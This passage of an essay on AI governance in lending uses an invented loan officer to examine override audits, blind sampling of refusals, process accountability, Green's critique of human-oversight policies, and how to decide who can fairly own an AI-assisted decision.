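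If the supervisor can only approve or reject Ruth's exception, approving it gets the nurse her mortgage, but the model keeps rejecting other parents. Somebody has to read the exceptions together and notice that six of them concern parental leave. Tunguz, an investor, discusses the writer Dan Davies's suggestion that managers meet the staff two levels below them. At Ruth's bank, the head of lending might then hear about parental leave directly from the officers, before a supervisor filtered it out. Tunguz doubts that such meetings are enough when AI produces so much information.

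Too many exceptions would create a new queue for staff. In *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, Hardoon (2026) complains that when an AI passes people so many cases that they become tired or inconsistent, companies treat this as a minor operational problem. He thinks companies should measure it as a failure of governance. When exceptions pile up faster than staff can read them, a bank could stop the model from issuing refusals until the staff catch up.

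To own a decision, a person needs the power to stop it. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that somebody must be able to suspend a system, order more review and accept responsibility when things go wrong. Otherwise, mistakes can take too long to stop. Entrepreneur describes an American electronics company where a marketing employee used AI to set prices, and a mistake in the instructions put a flagship device on sale at an 85% discount. The company took three hours to fix the mistake, by which time more than 700 customers had ordered the device. A named person with the power to stop the sale and an alert for any discount above 30% might have ended it in minutes. Without the alert, naming someone would mainly have established whom to blame afterwards.

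The right to stop a system can also be merely formal. If pausing a bank's model means losing a day's lending, and the owner's bonus depends on lending volume, the owner will hesitate. So it makes sense to ask whether anyone has ever stopped the system, and what happened to them afterwards.

### Counting overrides and what followed

Most companies could already count how often officers override the AI, but they would learn little from the count alone. A high number may mean that officers are catching the AI's mistakes or making their own, and a low number is just as ambiguous.

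Evidence from American courts shows why the results of overriding software matter more than the number of overrides. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies of judges who use software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. These judges had plenty of independence and often used it harmfully. They overrode many recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

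A bank can easily follow up on Ruth's overrides only when she approves a loan that the model would have refused, because it eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. When she refuses a loan, whether she is overriding the model or following it, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank can therefore have a good repayment record and still have wrongly refused many applicants without knowing it.

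One way round this is to have a second officer check a random sample of refusals. In another invented example, the model recommends refusing 320 of 1,000 applications. Officers overrule 20 of those refusals, and 18 of the borrowers repay, which looks excellent. The bank then picks 50 of the other 300 refusals at random, and a second officer reads them without seeing the score or the first decision. The second officer finds that five of the applicants met all the bank's lending rules, as the nurse did. That suggests about 30 wrongful refusals among the 300, although the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 65. The officers probably missed more of the model's mistakes than they caught.

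At ten minutes a file, this check takes the second officer a little over a day. It also protects Ruth, because it looks for mistakes in files where she agreed with the model as well as files where she didn't. But once managers use override counts to rank individual officers, the counts will start to reflect what managers want to see. Setting a target for disagreeing with the model would be as foolish as NaviHealth's target for staying close to its program's estimates.

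### Reviewing the good outcomes

Nobody at the bank reviewed the baker's loan, because it went well. But Ruth had set aside her doubts and followed the score, as she did with the nurse a month later. A review of the baker's file in March could have revealed this habit before anyone lost a home because of it.

Reviewing only the failures teaches staff that a lucky decision is a good one. It also hides the doubts people had about decisions that turned out well, because nobody has any reason to ask who nearly objected. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's point about unvoiced objections applies just as much to these decisions.

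Under outcome accountability, people answer for the result of a decision. The alternative is process accountability, under which they answer for how they reached it, whatever the result. Ruth controls whether she reads the payslips, but she has much less control over whether a baker's second shop attracts customers. Holding her to the process is fairer, and it gives her a reason to check files that would probably turn out fine anyway.

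In the simplest version, a reviewer would read a mixture of good and bad cases with the results hidden. We can't tell from the experiments on observers whether this would make loan officers more careful, but they do suggest why hiding the results is worthwhile. People in the driving study judged the same correct warning very differently depending on whether Alex crashed. But jurors gave the radiologist some credit for a more careful process even when the result was just as bad, so outcomes don't completely determine how people judge.

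Process accountability can also go wrong, usually by turning into a checklist. Ruth could tick "payslips reviewed" on every file without reading them. A reviewer with the same payslips would notice if her decision didn't fit them, but only by reading them properly, which also takes time.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Green doubts that better reviewing by individuals can make them the real owners of a decision. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

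He thinks all three approaches fail. The word "solely" leaves out most important cases, because a person already makes the final decision in them. Discretion doesn't help much if people use it badly, and they tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice because they are poor at telling them apart. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, and one of its usual ingredients, the freedom to overrule the software, is already normal in courts.

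His second criticism is that these rules let a government agency buy a faulty algorithm, promise that a human will check it, and then blame that human. The promise makes the purchase look safe and leaves the people who bought the algorithm less accountable. Green is writing about governments, but he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere, and the bank's position is very similar.

Green himself cites some evidence against his view. In a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. So people can sometimes do this, and it would be useful to know what helped the staff there. Perhaps they had other information about each family, as Ruth had the payslips.

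It is also hard to tell when an override is a mistake. A judge who detains someone with a low risk score may be considering something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a particular witness. That can justify some individual overrides, but it doesn't explain why Black defendants fared worse than other defendants with the same scores.

Defenders of human oversight could reply that many reviewers fail because they lack time or support, and that institutions should fix those conditions before giving up on the reviewers. The European AI Act's duties on training, authority and support follow that logic. The argument is fair in Ruth's case, since her bank gives her only 72 seconds, but weaker for judges, who had the authority and still often made things worse. Hardoon would instead test humans as rigorously as machines. He points out that call centres demand full transcripts and constant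 monitoring from AI voice agents but judge their human staff mainly on samples of calls.

Green's solution is institutional oversight, which would keep people involved in decisions. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it must justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way it proposes. The public can then review the justification, and the agency can't start until it has approval.

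Ruth's bank could apply the first half of this before launch by slipping 50 invented applications with known mistakes into the officers' normal queues. If the officers caught only 15, the bank should not list their review as a safeguard. The head of lending would have to improve the conditions, fix the model or leave it switched off.

Newer systems strengthen Green's case in one respect. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that AI agents spread judgement across goals, design choices and continuous adjustments, so a person who reviews the final output comes in too late. Reviewing more outputs wouldn't help much, so somebody has to own the goals.

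### When a named owner is a scapegoat

The main objection to naming an owner is that the owner will nearly always be Ruth. Senior people choose whose name goes on the form and have an obvious reason not to choose their own. SmarterArticles warns that a rule meant to stop companies from blaming the machine will move the blame to the nearest employee who signed something. Hardoon adds that having a named person to blame feels tidy, which may be part of the appeal of naming an owner.

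A simple test of whether a person really owns a decision is whether they had the authority, information and time to decide otherwise. Several writers include parts of this test. Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, says a person is answerable for a decision only if they understood the context, weighed the trade-offs and could have chosen differently. Tunguz quotes the principle, apparently from Davies, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Vincze and FedScoop both include time.

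| Person | Authority | Information | Time | What they can fairly own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 40 files a day | Some, with a supervisor's signature | The payslips, but not how the model treats leave | Enough to read the file and make a few overrides | Ignoring the payslips |
| Ruth, 400 files a day | The same on paper | In the file, mostly unread | No | Very little |
| Head of lending, before the complaint | Yes | Available from a simple test that he never ran | Yes | Using the model without checking it |
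| Head of lending, after the complaint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every similar refusal from then on |

The third row shows that the test must also count what a person could reasonably have found out, not only what they knew. Otherwise, the head of lending could protect himself by never looking. This requires much less of Ruth, who had no access to the model and no time to test it.

Under this test, each excuse shifts responsibility to someone else. If Ruth had no time, whoever set the number of files owns the result. Responsibility for a missing signature falls on whoever required one, and responsibility for missing information falls on whoever bought the model without asking for it. If the search stops at Ruth's supervisor, who says the queue comes from above, the nurse is back where she started, with three polite letters. The search should continue until it reaches a person who could have changed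 the condition, and in a bank that person can usually be identified by job title.

The best time to apply the test is when the bank is about to put a name on the form, before anything goes wrong. Someone other than the head of lending should ask the questions, and the proposed owner should be able to refuse. Ruth might agree to own 40 decisions a day but not 400, or to own her reading of each file but not the model's cut-off. If she can't say that without risking her job, she doesn't have much authority over the 400 mortgages either.
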